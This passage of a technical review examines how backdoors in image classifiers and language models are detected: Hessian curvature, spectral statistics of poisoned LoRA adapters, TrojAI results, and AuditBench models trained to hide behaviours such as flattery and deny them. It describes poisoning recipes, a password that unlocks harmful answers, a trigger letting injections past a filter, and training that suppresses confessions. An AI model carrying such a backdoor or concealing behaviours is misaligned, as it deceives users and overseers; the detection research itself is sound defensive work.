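where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share. Suppose the top eigenvalue is 50 on clean images and 2,000 on poisoned ones, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. If the clean Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, the top eigenvalue of the average is at least 200, four times the clean value. This could affect the 2024 results, where the description of the data is ambiguous. It can't explain the 2023 results, which used clean images only.

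The choice of attack doesn't fully explain the difference either. BadNets and the blended attack appear in both the 2023 paper and the benchmark, but their 2023 values are more than three times the WaNet value that Wu and colleagues call very sharp. How the attacker installs the backdoor seems to matter. In work that Granziol and Flynn cite, backdoors installed by changing the weights directly had lower curvature than those installed by poisoning.

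The training recipe can easily change curvature. On a quadratic loss with curvature $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the model leaves that minimum. A higher learning rate therefore lowers the maximum curvature at which training can settle, with or without a backdoor.

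This also complicates the purification results. Karim and colleagues fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.01. At that rate the limit is a curvature of 200, or 380 with the usual momentum of 0.9, and all four backdoored models started well above both figures. The calculation is only approximate for a real network and a different set of images, but it suggests that a clean model of the same sharpness would have become flatter too. Fine-tuning a clean model in the same way would have tested this.

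Some evidence links the backdoor more closely to the curvature. When Karim and colleagues retrained only the last layer with ordinary gradient descent, the top eigenvalue stayed between 447 and 613, and the attacks still succeeded more than 93% of the time. When they retrained the same layer with their own optimiser, which adjusts its steps to an estimate of the curvature, the eigenvalue and the attack success rate both fell sharply. But both drops could also depend on how far fine-tuning moved the model. By contrast, Wu and colleagues found that the loss became sharper on both clean and poisoned data after they applied four defences to BadNets and blended models, especially after two that prune neurons or unlearn suspected poison. Flattening is therefore not a reliable sign that a backdoor is gone.

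The learning rate can also determine whether poisoning produces a working backdoor. Granziol and Flynn poisoned 0.1% of CIFAR-10 and trained with two learning rates. The attack succeeded 2% of the time with a rate of 0.01 and 77% with 0.03. A fair comparison of curvature therefore needs backdoored and clean models trained with the same recipe. It also needs a control model trained on triggered images with correct labels, because the explanation about two distributions would apply equally to that model.

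### Different curvature for the same function

Even with identical data, two models that compute exactly the same function can have different Hessians. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and should output 1 when the input is 1. Its loss and Hessian are

$$L = \tfrac12(ab-1)^2, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 2ab-1 \\ 2ab-1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Wherever $ab = 1$, the loss is zero and the Hessian's eigenvalues are $a^2 + b^2$ and 0. The top eigenvalue is 2 at $(1, 1)$ and 100.01 at $(10, 0.1)$, although the network multiplies its input by 1 in both cases and so gives identical outputs. The trace changes in the same way, but the stable rank is 1 at both points.

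However, stable rank isn't invariant in general. Adding a second, independent pair of weights with the loss $\tfrac12(cd-1)^2$ gives a counterexample. With all four weights at 1, the nonzero eigenvalues are 2 and 2, so the stable rank is 2. Changing only the first pair to $(10, 0.1)$ leaves the function the same, but the eigenvalues become 100.01 and 2, and the stable rank falls to 1.0004.

Real networks allow many such changes. In a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the output. Batch normalisation, which the residual networks above use, cancels the scale of the weights just before it, so halving those weights leaves the function essentially unchanged but quadruples the curvature with respect to them. Two training recipes that differ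 only in weight decay could therefore produce a difference in sharpness unrelated to what the models learned.

Weight differences also depend on the parametrisation, though this matters less for two fine-tunes of the same base model. For networks trained from scratch, as in the sharpness comparisons, a researcher could at least rescale the weights to a common standard before computing the Hessian.

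### Backdoors in flat directions

A backdoor could also avoid changing the weights along sharp directions. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that a stealthy backdoor must avoid such changes because they would damage performance on clean data. They tested this on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough for them to compute the whole Hessian.

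They first trained the network on clean images of handwritten digits and then continued training on poisoned images, whose trigger was a faint pattern of random noise. The final network classified 93.5% of clean images correctly, and the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time. They subtracted the weights after the first stage from the final weights to get the change that installed the backdoor, then compared this change with the eigenvectors of the Hessian, computed on 50 trusted clean images.

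Only 127 eigenvectors accounted for 90% of the total eigenvalue mass. The backdoor's weight change lay mostly in the flat directions, outside the sharpest ones. Similarly, capturing 90% of the squared length of the loss gradients took 208 eigenvectors for clean images and 1,605 for triggered images.

To see why the top eigenvalue would miss such a backdoor, write the weight change as a sum of steps $c_i$ along the eigenvectors. The loss on clean data rises by about

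$$\tfrac12\sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2.$$

If one direction has a curvature of 100 and another 0.01, a step of length 1 raises the loss by 50 along the first and by 0.005 along the second. A backdoor that preserves clean accuracy can therefore move the weights along the second direction with little effect on the loss. To the extent that the loss is quadratic, the Hessian is the same before and after the step, so the top eigenvalue is 100 in both models. Stable rank would barely change either. Even if the backdoor doubled the curvature in a thousand directions from 0.01 to 0.02, the sum of squared eigenvalues would rise by only 0.3, compared with 10,000 from the top eigenvalue alone.

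The toy experiment is weaker evidence about where backdoors lie than these figures suggest. With ten classes, each image contributes at most nine dimensions to the main part of the Hessian, so 50 images contribute at most 450. More than 96% of the 12,500 directions were therefore nearly flat, and almost any weight change would have been mostly in those directions. Keenan and colleagues compared the backdoor's weight change with the clean network's weights, but the change from equally long clean training would have been a better comparison. The clean and trusted images were also all of the digit zero, so gradients for clean images of other digits might have spread out as well.

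Keenan and colleagues use the flat directions to flag individual inputs. Their method perturbs the weights randomly, with larger changes along flat directions, and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted inputs. It outperformed the detectors they compared it with on several image datasets. But the method needs a triggered input, so an auditor who has only clean inputs can't use it to decide whether a model has a backdoor.

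### The Hessian with respect to the inputs

Granziol and Flynn propose measuring a different Hessian, $\nabla_x^2 L$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. For an image classifier, it describes how the loss curves as the pixels change while the weights stay fixed. It depends only on the function that the network computes, so rescaling the weights without changing that function doesn't affect it. However, it does change with the scale of the inputs, so recording pixels from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 divides every eigenvalue by 65,025.

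Their reasoning starts from the size of the changes. Poisoning may move the weights a long way, so an expansion around the old weights need not be accurate. A trigger, by contrast, is often a small change $\delta$ to the input, for which

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta^\top \nabla_x L + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top \nabla_x^2 L\,\delta.$$

Adding the trigger hardly changes a clean model's loss but greatly raises a backdoored model's loss. Suppose a backdoored model with ten classes assigns a probability of 99% to the attacker's label and divides the rest equally. The loss for the true label is then $\ln 900$, or about 6.8. If the original loss and gradient are near zero, the curvature along the trigger $\delta$ has to be about $2 \times 6.8/\|\delta\|^2$, which is 3.4 for a trigger that changes four pixels by 1 each. The backdoor should therefore add a large eigenvalue whose eigenvector resembles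 the trigger.

Linear regression with squared error shows how different the two Hessians are. If the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $\beta$ is the vector of fitted weights, then for a single output, up to constant factors,

$$\nabla_\beta^2 L = X^\top X, \qquad \nabla_x^2 L = \beta\beta^\top.$$

A trigger adds a rank-one term to the Hessian with respect to the weights, much as in spectral signatures. But this Hessian doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the same for a backdoored model and its matched control. The Hessian with respect to the input does depend on what the model learned, but its stable rank is always 1 because $\beta\beta^\top$ has only one nonzero eigenvalue. Any trace of the backdoor is in that eigenvalue and its eigenvector.

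Granziol and Flynn used random matrix theory, the study of eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries, to calculate how strongly $\beta$ aligns with the trigger. In their model, the inputs are pure noise with variance 1 in each dimension, and half have the label +1 and half −1. The attacker takes a share $\theta$ of the data from the −1 group, adds a trigger of length $\alpha$ in direction $v$, and changes the label to +1. Without regularisation, the component of $\beta$ along $v$ approaches

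$$\frac{\alpha\theta}{1+\alpha^2\theta}.$$

(The paper gives twice this value, but its variance formula matches the smaller one.) The rest of $\beta$ is noise from the finite sample. The table gives an example with a trigger of length 3 and 13 dimensions per 1,000 samples, about the ratio in the MNIST digit dataset.

| Poisoned share | Triggered inputs that receive the label +1 | Share of $\|\beta\|^2$ along the trigger |
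|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 53% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 76% | 5% |
| 10% | 99% | 67% |

Untriggered inputs receive the label +1 half the time. With 1% of the data poisoned, the backdoor already has a clear effect, but the top eigenvector consists almost entirely of noise.

Experiments on trained classifiers show a similar pattern. Granziol and Flynn put a small cross in the corner of 10% of the MNIST images of digits other than zero and labelled them as zeros. In softmax regression, a linear classifier, the cross was clearly visible in the top eigenvector of the input Hessian. In a related comparison using logistic regression, poisoning substantially raised the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian but only marginally raised that of the weight Hessian. As they reduced the poisoned share for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue stopped standing out and its eigenvector stopped resembling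 the trigger well before the attack stopped working. The match was even less precise on ImageNet. They considered only triggers that add the same signal to every input, which excludes attacks such as WaNet.

They tried the method on one language model, GPT-2, which they had fine-tuned to answer harmful questions when the prompt contained the password "masterofthemanor" and to refuse otherwise. They ranked every token in the vocabulary by its weight in the top eigenvector. The password's five tokens ranked between about 30,000 and 49,000 in the clean model, and between 57 and 97 in the backdoored one. Their weights were still small, at most 0.016 compared with 0.63 for the highest token. Several of the top tokens, such as "chemicals", probably reflect the harmful answers in the training data. An auditor who didn't know the password would have had to find its five tokens among the top hundred.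 The comparison also lacks a model trained to refuse despite the password, so the rise in rank may partly come from training on those tokens rather than from the backdoor.

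## Spectral statistics of poisoned LoRA adapters

An auditor has to run a suspect model on suitable prompts to compute an input Hessian, but can examine a LoRA adapter without running anything. The base model stays frozen, so the update $\Delta W = BA$ contains everything that fine-tuning changed. People share so many adapters on sites such as Hugging Face that testing each one against guessed triggers would be slow. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained a classifier on a few statistics of the adapters' weights, and it made no errors on test adapters for three base models. It is less clear whether the classifier learned to recognise backdoors or the way the poisoned adapters had been trained.

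### Twenty numbers per adapter

The classifier examines only the 21st layer. Each layer's attention mechanism has four weight matrices, called projections. The query and key projections determine which earlier tokens a token attends to, the value projection determines what information it takes from them, and the output projection writes the result back into the network's running state. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute five statistics of $\Delta W$ for each projection.

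| Statistic | Definition | Effect of doubling $\Delta W$ |
|---|---|---|
| Top singular value | $\sigma_1$ | Doubles |
| Frobenius norm | $\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$ | Doubles |
| Energy concentration | $E = \sigma_1 / \sum_i \sigma_i$ | None |
| Spectral entropy | $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, with $p_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j \sigma_j$ | None |
| Kurtosis | Fourth moment of the matrix entries about their mean, divided by their squared variance | None |

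Spectral entropy is the logarithm of Roy and Vetterli's effective rank. Stable rank isn't on the list, but the first two statistics determine it.

Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and it equals 3 for a Gaussian. It may seem unrelated to the singular values, but it partly repeats their information. Suppose the coordinates of the singular vectors behave like independent Gaussian numbers. Each entry of $\Delta W$ is then a sum of products of two Gaussians, weighted by the singular values, and

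$$\text{kurtosis} - 3 = \frac{6\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\big(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\big)^2} = \frac{6}{\mathrm{PR}(\Delta W)},$$

where PR is the participation ratio. An update with 16 equal singular values has a kurtosis of about 3.4, and an update with only one has a kurtosis of 9. Kurtosis also rises if a few rows or columns contain most of the change, which the singular values alone can't reveal.

The singular values are cheap to compute because the adapter has low rank. A QR factorisation writes each thin factor as a matrix with perpendicular columns of length one times a small square matrix, $B = Q_B R_B$ and $A^\top = Q_A R_A$. This gives

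$$\Delta W = Q_B \,(R_B R_A^\top)\, Q_A^\top.$$

The outer matrices only rotate, so $\Delta W$ has the same nonzero singular values as $R_B R_A^\top$. For a rank-16 adapter, that matrix is $16 \times 16$, whatever the model's size.

Five statistics for each of four projections give 20 numbers per adapter. The classifier standardises each number by subtracting its average over the training adapters and dividing by its standard deviation. Logistic regression then combines the standardised values $z$ into a score between 0 and 1:

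$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top z + b)}}.$$

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues train the 20 weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that poisoned adapters score high and benign ones low. They set the threshold using separate validation adapters. If the two groups' scores don't overlap there, they place the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest benign score to the lowest poisoned one.

### Perfect accuracy on two triggers

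Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B each had their own adapter collection and classifier. The table gives the numbers for each base model.

| | Benign | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 400, from eight datasets | 100 |
| Test | 50, from four of the same datasets | 50 |

The benign datasets cover instruction following, reasoning, question answering, coding and classification. Half of the poisoned adapters had the rare token "cf" as their trigger, and the other half had the phrase "Important update:". The attacker's target output was evidently some form of the word "HACKED". Poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples. The classifier was fitted on a random 80% of the calibration adapters, and its threshold was set on the rest.

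All three classifiers had 100% accuracy and an AUC of 1 on the test adapters. Fifty benign test adapters per model are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 5%, which would be far too high for screening a public site where poisoned adapters are rare.

The test adapters differed from the calibration adapters in random seed and data slice, but used the same two triggers and range of poisoning rates. The results therefore show that the classifier recognises new examples of two known attacks. Both attacks make the model write a fixed word, which may be an unusually easy behaviour to detect. The tests included nothing like the topic-triggered backdoors of Petrowitsch and colleagues.

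The training recipe is a greater concern. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues call their collection "matched" because its composition is identical for each base model, but they don't state which dataset the poisoned adapters started from, how many examples it had, or whether the learning rate and number of steps were the same as for the benign adapters. As with MIST, the detector may have learned to recognise a different training script.

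Their appendix also distinguishes the "finetuned layer" from the others, which suggests that each adapter changed only one layer. An adapter that changes every layer could spread its backdoor across them, leaving less of it in the layer that the classifier uses. In a separate sweep over layers, they combined four rescaled measures into a score of how distinguishable the two groups were. The score was 0.27 for adapters at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. It varied less with rank than with layer, going from 0.61 at rank 8 to 0.75 at rank 32 for adapters at layer 21.

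The strongest evidence that the poisoned data affected the spectrum comes from the top singular vector. For the output projection in Llama, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues listed the 20 tokens that this vector's output direction promotes most strongly. They recorded the position of the first token related to "HACKED", or 21 if there was none. The average position was 21 for benign adapters, 20.4 with 1% poisoning, 9.6 with 3% and 4.8 with 5%. A difference in learning rate is unlikely to produce that particular word. But a model trained to write "HACKED" without any trigger might show the same pattern, so the test identifies the output but not whether it depends on a trigger.

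At 1% poisoning, the word was almost always absent from the list, yet the classifier caught every poisoned test adapter. The paper doesn't report how often the triggers worked, so some of the adapters counted as poisoned may not have had a working backdoor.

### Norms and spectral shape

To find which of the five statistics distinguishes poisoned adapters, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested each one separately on the calibration adapters and averaged the AUC over the four projections. When an AUC fell below 0.5, they reversed its direction, because the same statistic could be higher in poisoned adapters for one model and lower for another.

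| Statistic | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Energy concentration | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The two measures of size were the weakest, so a simple difference in norm can't explain the perfect accuracy. Weak measures can still work well together, though. Suppose the top singular value is half the Frobenius norm in every benign adapter and 60% of it in every poisoned one, while the Frobenius norms in both groups range from 1 to 4. The groups overlap heavily on either measure alone, but the ratio of the two separates the groups perfectly, giving a stable rank of 4 for the benign adapters and about 2.8 for the poisoned ones.

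The opposite pattern appears in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026). Lelle trained rank-16 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to classify prompts as "INJECTION", meaning an attempt to override a system's instructions, or "BENIGN". The training set had 546 examples. Lelle poisoned it by adding copies of some injection prompts, prefixed with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and labelled as benign. The trigger would let an attacker get injections past a security filter.

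Lelle compared 4 clean adapters with 30 poisoned ones, which used three seeds for each number of added examples from 15 to 24. The adapters were all trained for 200 steps with the same learning rate and batch size. Each adapter changed 196 matrices, seven in each of 28 layers, including both attention projections and feed-forward (MLP) matrices. For each matrix, Lelle divided the Frobenius norm by the square root of the number of entries, which gives the typical size of an entry, and computed measures of spectral shape. The table shows how well averages and other summaries over the matrices separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones.

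| Feature | AUC | In poisoned adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the norm across matrices | 1.00 | Higher |
| Average norm, MLP matrices | 0.99 | Higher |
| Attention norm divided by MLP norm | 0.99 | Lower |
| Average norm, all matrices | 0.98 | Higher |
| Average spectral entropy, MLP matrices | 0.92 | Lower |
| Average spectral entropy, all matrices | 0.81 | Lower |
| Average participation ratio, all matrices | 0.78 | Lower |
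| Other measures of spectral concentration | 0.52–0.64 | Mixed |

One number per adapter, based only on norms, thus separated the groups perfectly. Lelle concludes that the data "decisively" reject the idea that a backdoor is a dominant singular direction. That is too strong, because entropy in the MLP matrices was lower in the poisoned adapters, as expected if a backdoor were such a direction, and it ranked 110 of the 120 pairs correctly. But spectral shape added nothing beyond what the norms provided.

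The two studies probably disagree about norms because their clean adapters differ. Lelle's clean adapters share one task and one recipe, so their norms are almost identical and even a small shift stands out. Poisoning raised the average norm by 0.4% to 1.4% in the attention projections and by 1.9% to 2.9% in the MLP matrices. The clean adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cover eight datasets, and differences between the datasets could easily hide a shift of that size.

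Lelle's perfect separation (an AUC of 1) also rests on a small gap between the clean and poisoned adapters. The standard deviation of the norm ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 in the clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 in the poisoned ones, in units of 10⁻⁴. Lelle describes the gap as roughly ten times the spread among the clean adapters, but by these ranges it is about a third of that spread. There were only four clean adapters, and one more could have closed the gap.

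### Norm changes without a working backdoor

Because Lelle kept the recipe fixed, a longer run or a higher learning rate can't explain the difference in norms. The poisoned examples must have caused it, but not necessarily by creating a backdoor. In the adapters trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, the trigger worked at most 2% of the time, no more often than in a clean adapter. Yet these adapters scored 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113 on the same statistic, all above the highest clean value of 1.052. The adapter trained with 5 poisoned examples also scored higher than the average for adapters trained with 15, where the trigger worked about 30% of the time.

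Each of these three numbers comes from a single adapter, so the pattern needs replication. Still, it suggests that the statistic responds to something else about the added examples, perhaps the difficulty of fitting labels that contradict the rest of the data. Training with the same number of mislabelled prompts but no trigger would test this. Lelle also did not train a matched control in which the RFC phrase appeared with correct labels.

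These results also bear on the poisoned adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, because the lowest poisoning rate there, 1%, is close to Lelle's 5 examples in 551. The comparison is loose because the task and model differ, but a classifier that detects every adapter poisoned at that rate could be responding to the training data rather than to a working backdoor.

The matrix whose norm changes most doesn't necessarily implement the backdoor. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on triggered prompts and replaced the outputs of one type of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with those of a clean adapter. Before any replacement, the attack succeeded on 73% of the prompts.

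| Matrix | Rise in norm from poisoning | Lowest attack success after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| MLP gate | 2.9% | 10% |
| MLP down-projection | 1.9% | 3% |
| Attention value | 0.4% | 47% |

In an experiment with one poisoned and one clean adapter, the down-projection, which writes the MLP's result back into the network's running state, had the greatest effect on the attack, although its norm had risen less than the gate's. A detector that examines only attention projections could therefore miss much of a backdoor in an adapter that also trains the MLP.

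### Dependence on the training recipe

An auditor rarely knows the training recipe as precisely as Lelle did, and even small differences in recipe can outweigh the effect of poisoning. LoRA training starts with $B = 0$, so $\Delta W = BA$ starts at zero. While $A$ changes little, the size of $\Delta W$ depends on how far $B$ has moved. That distance is proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps if all the steps point in the same direction, or times the square root of the number of steps if they point in random directions.

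Training for 10% more steps would therefore raise the norm by roughly 5% to 10% in these idealised cases, and a 10% higher learning rate would raise it by about 10%. Poisoning raised Lelle's best statistic by only 4% on average, so a clean adapter from a slightly longer run could look more suspicious than a poisoned one.

Lelle varied the adapter's rank, but not the learning rate or the number of steps, which have a similar effect. The table shows the results of applying the threshold from rank 16 to adapters of other ranks. The values are standard deviations of the norm across matrices, in units of 10⁻⁵.

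| Rank | Clean range | Poisoned range | Clean adapters flagged | Poisoned adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The statistic separates poisoned from clean adapters at all three ranks, but a threshold set at one rank does not work at the other two. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's files and train clean adapters of the same rank for comparison. The learning rate and the number of training steps are harder to recover.

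Rescaling all weight differences to a common norm removes differences in overall scale, and stable rank does not depend on scale. Neither makes a classifier independent of the training recipe, because extra training can add new directions to $\Delta W$ as well as enlarge existing ones, and different datasets change the weights in different directions. Energy concentration, entropy and kurtosis can therefore all reflect the task or the length of training.

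### Loss of accuracy at seven billion parameters

Khilar cites Lelle's finding that AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B with the same data, trigger, rank and number of steps, using 4 clean adapters and 19 poisoned ones with 3 to 50 poisoned examples each. The standard deviation of the norm had an AUC of 0.645, and the best of the 19 features, the average norm of the MLP matrices, reached only 0.70. That feature detected 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters when the threshold was set just above the highest clean value.

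The old threshold also failed. The larger model's values were about 40% lower, between 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, so a threshold of 10.52 × 10⁻⁵ would flag nothing. A behavioural test that ran each adapter with a set of candidate prefixes did work at 7B with its old threshold, but it had an advantage because its prefixes included references to other RFC documents.

The backdoors themselves were not weaker in the larger model. With 15 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 96% of the time at 7B and 31% at 1.5B. The change was in the ratio of signal to noise:

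| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift from poisoning | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.53 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ratio | 4.2 | 0.26 |

Most of the variation at 7B came from the random seed. Adapters with seed 1 had values of at most 6.00, while those with seed 42 had values of at least 6.23, regardless of the number of poisoned examples. A researcher could compare clean and poisoned adapters with the same seed, but an auditor doesn't know the seed of a suspect adapter.

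The two AUCs are not strictly comparable, because six of the poisoned 7B adapters had only 3 or 5 poisoned examples and mostly weak backdoors, while the 1.5B comparison used adapters with at least 15. This difference can't explain the whole fall in AUC, because the three 7B adapters with 15 poisoned examples had highly effective backdoors but the same average value as the clean adapters, 6.13.

It is also unclear how much of the fall is due to size. Lelle tested only one 7B model, and results also differed between small models. On Llama 3.2 1B, the standard deviation of the norm had an AUC of 0.56, while the average norm perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. Any one feature would separate them perfectly by chance one time in twenty, and Lelle tried many. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested no model larger than 3 billion parameters. Their adapters also varied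 more between base models than between benign and poisoned versions, so an auditor would need a labelled collection for each base model. Khilar considers the need for labelled poisoned adapters a basic limitation of such classifiers.

### Weight analysis in the TrojAI programme

The TrojAI programme has tested weight statistics on a wider range of models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a detector that computes many statistics for each layer or channel of a network, including stable rank, several norms, the condition number, kurtosis and the leading singular values. A conventional classifier, such as a random forest, learns how to combine these statistics by training on models labelled as clean or backdoored. The table shows the detector's results in seven rounds of the programme.

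| Round | Task | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 15 | Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 |

Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes. A detector that always gave a probability of 50% would score 0.69, which is better than the result in round 18, even though the AUC is above chance. An auditor who trusted those probabilities would be seriously misled. The results are for all the statistics together, so they don't show whether stable rank contributed anything beyond the norms.

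In a related approach, *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) fits a linear classifier to the weights themselves instead of summary statistics, after normalising them and subtracting a reference model's weights. Reese and colleagues explain that the weights also have to be sorted, because reordering hidden units doesn't change what a network does. Singular values don't have this problem, since they stay the same when rows or columns are reordered.

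Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models for which a reference set is available, but is much less effective on large, complex architectures. They attribute this to a large network's ability to build a strong response to the trigger from many small weight changes, where a small network needs larger ones. A network that needs all its parameters for a difficult task also has less room to hide a backdoor than an oversized network with an easy task. They consider trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor, arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew.

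For a fixed dataset and type of trigger, they found that detection accuracy fell as model size increased. They advise caution about this result because larger models yield more statistics, and a classifier with more inputs needs more labelled models to avoid overfitting. Architecture is another confounder, since backdoors may be easier to detect in some designs than in others. Size also can't easily explain the differences between rounds. The lowest AUC was in round 18, where the detector also ran fastest, which suggests that the models there were small.

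Each feature in Lelle's results was a single number with no weights to fit, so there was no large classifier to overfit. The results still fall sharply at 7B, which makes it less likely that the trend in TrojAI was only a side effect of having more statistics.

### Tests for a spectral classifier

A simple model shows why high accuracy on held-out adapters is not enough. Let $y$ be 1 for a poisoned adapter and 0 for a benign one, and let $r$ be some feature of the recipe or task, such as the number of training steps. Suppose a spectral statistic is

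$$x = \beta y + \gamma r + \text{noise}.$$

The difference between the average poisoned and the average benign adapter is then

$$\beta + \gamma\,(\bar r_{\text{poisoned}} - \bar r_{\text{benign}}).$$

The classifier sees only the total. If the poisoned adapters had longer training runs, the second term can produce perfect separation even when $\beta$ is zero. A random split into training and test adapters doesn't reveal this, because the same difference in training length appears in both parts. Three tests address the problem more directly:

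- **A norm-only baseline.** The same classifier is fitted to the Frobenius norms alone. If it does as well as the full version, the spectral shape is unnecessary. The baseline should leave out the top singular value, because together with the Frobenius norm it determines the stable rank.
- **Whole recipes and attack types held out.** The classifier is tested on adapters with learning rates, training lengths, triggers and behaviours that never occurred in its training data. A rule that depends on one script or one payload should then fail.
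- **Matched benign adapters.** For each poisoned adapter, a benign one is trained on the same task with the same amount of data and the same settings. This makes the second term zero for everything that was matched.

| Test | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Lelle |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-only baseline | Only one statistic at a time; norms were weak | Yes; norms did better than spectral shape |
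| Held-out recipes | No | Only rank; the threshold failed |
| Held-out attack types | No; both triggers were in the training and test sets | No; a second trigger was tested only on behaviour |
| Matched task and data size | Not stated | Yes, apart from the added poisoned examples |

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues could run the norm-only baseline on their existing adapters by refitting the classifier on the four Frobenius norms. They could also split those adapters by trigger, training the classifier on the ones with "cf" and testing it on the ones with "Important update:". Matching the recipes might require new benign adapters.

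## Stable rank and hidden behaviours in the AuditBench models

The poisoned adapters in the classifier studies mostly made the models output a fixed word or a wrong label. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released a more varied set of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely discloses when asked. Only some of these behaviours are strictly backdoors. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, so the user's employer acts as a trigger. Another has no trigger because it flatters every user.

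Other researchers later found that most of the matrices in these models' weight differences had a stable rank between 1 and 2. They used this finding to get many of the models to reveal their behaviours. We can't tell from this set whether a low stable rank is itself a sign of a hidden behaviour, because all 56 models have a hidden behaviour.

### Two adapters in each model

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. They first trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter to implant a behaviour, using either invented documents describing PRISM-4's behaviour or chat transcripts demonstrating it. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked about hidden behaviours, so Sheshadri and colleagues froze the first adapter and trained a second one to suppress confessions. They used either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers with the confession removed or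 Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions. Combining the two implanting methods with the two suppression methods gives four models for each behaviour.

The table compares the two ways of implanting hidden behaviours. The step counts are calculated from one pass through the data in batches of eight, and the confession rates are those Sheshadri and colleagues reported when they announced the models.

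| | Documents | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 40,000 documents | 3,000 demonstrations and 3,000 ordinary chats |
| Training steps | About 5,000 | About 750 |
| Confession rate before suppression | About 51% | About 9% |
| Confession rate after KTO | About 2% | About 1% |

The finished model contains the sum of the two adapters. Up to constant factors, its weight difference from the base model is

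$$\Delta W = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2,$$

where the first product comes from implanting the behaviour and the second from suppressing confessions.

### Keeping only the first singular component

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents a method called SVD rank truncation. Its developers proceeded as follows.

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of $\Delta W$ for every matrix that the adapter changes.
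2. Keep only the first component, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$, and add it to the base model's matrix.
3. Ask the resulting model 15 general questions that invite a confession, such as which quirk it would normally avoid mentioning.
4. Give the answers to GPT-5, which makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.
5. Have another language model judge whether any of the guesses is right.

Stable rank determines how much of the weight difference remains after the second step, truncation to the first component. That component's share of the squared Frobenius norm is $\sigma_1^2/\|\Delta W\|_F^2$, the reciprocal of the stable rank. Truncation therefore keeps 80% of the squared norm at a stable rank of 1.25 and half at a stable rank of 2.

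The developers repeated the experiment nine times. The success rate was 85% to 98% for models trained on documents and 18% to 38% for models trained on transcripts. In one example, the model that favours Anthropic's researchers gave a bland answer with its full adapter. With only the first component, its answer was that it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations. The method worked well on behaviours that appear in most conversations, such as deferring to users, and poorly on those that need a particular context, such as inserting vulnerabilities when writing reward functions.

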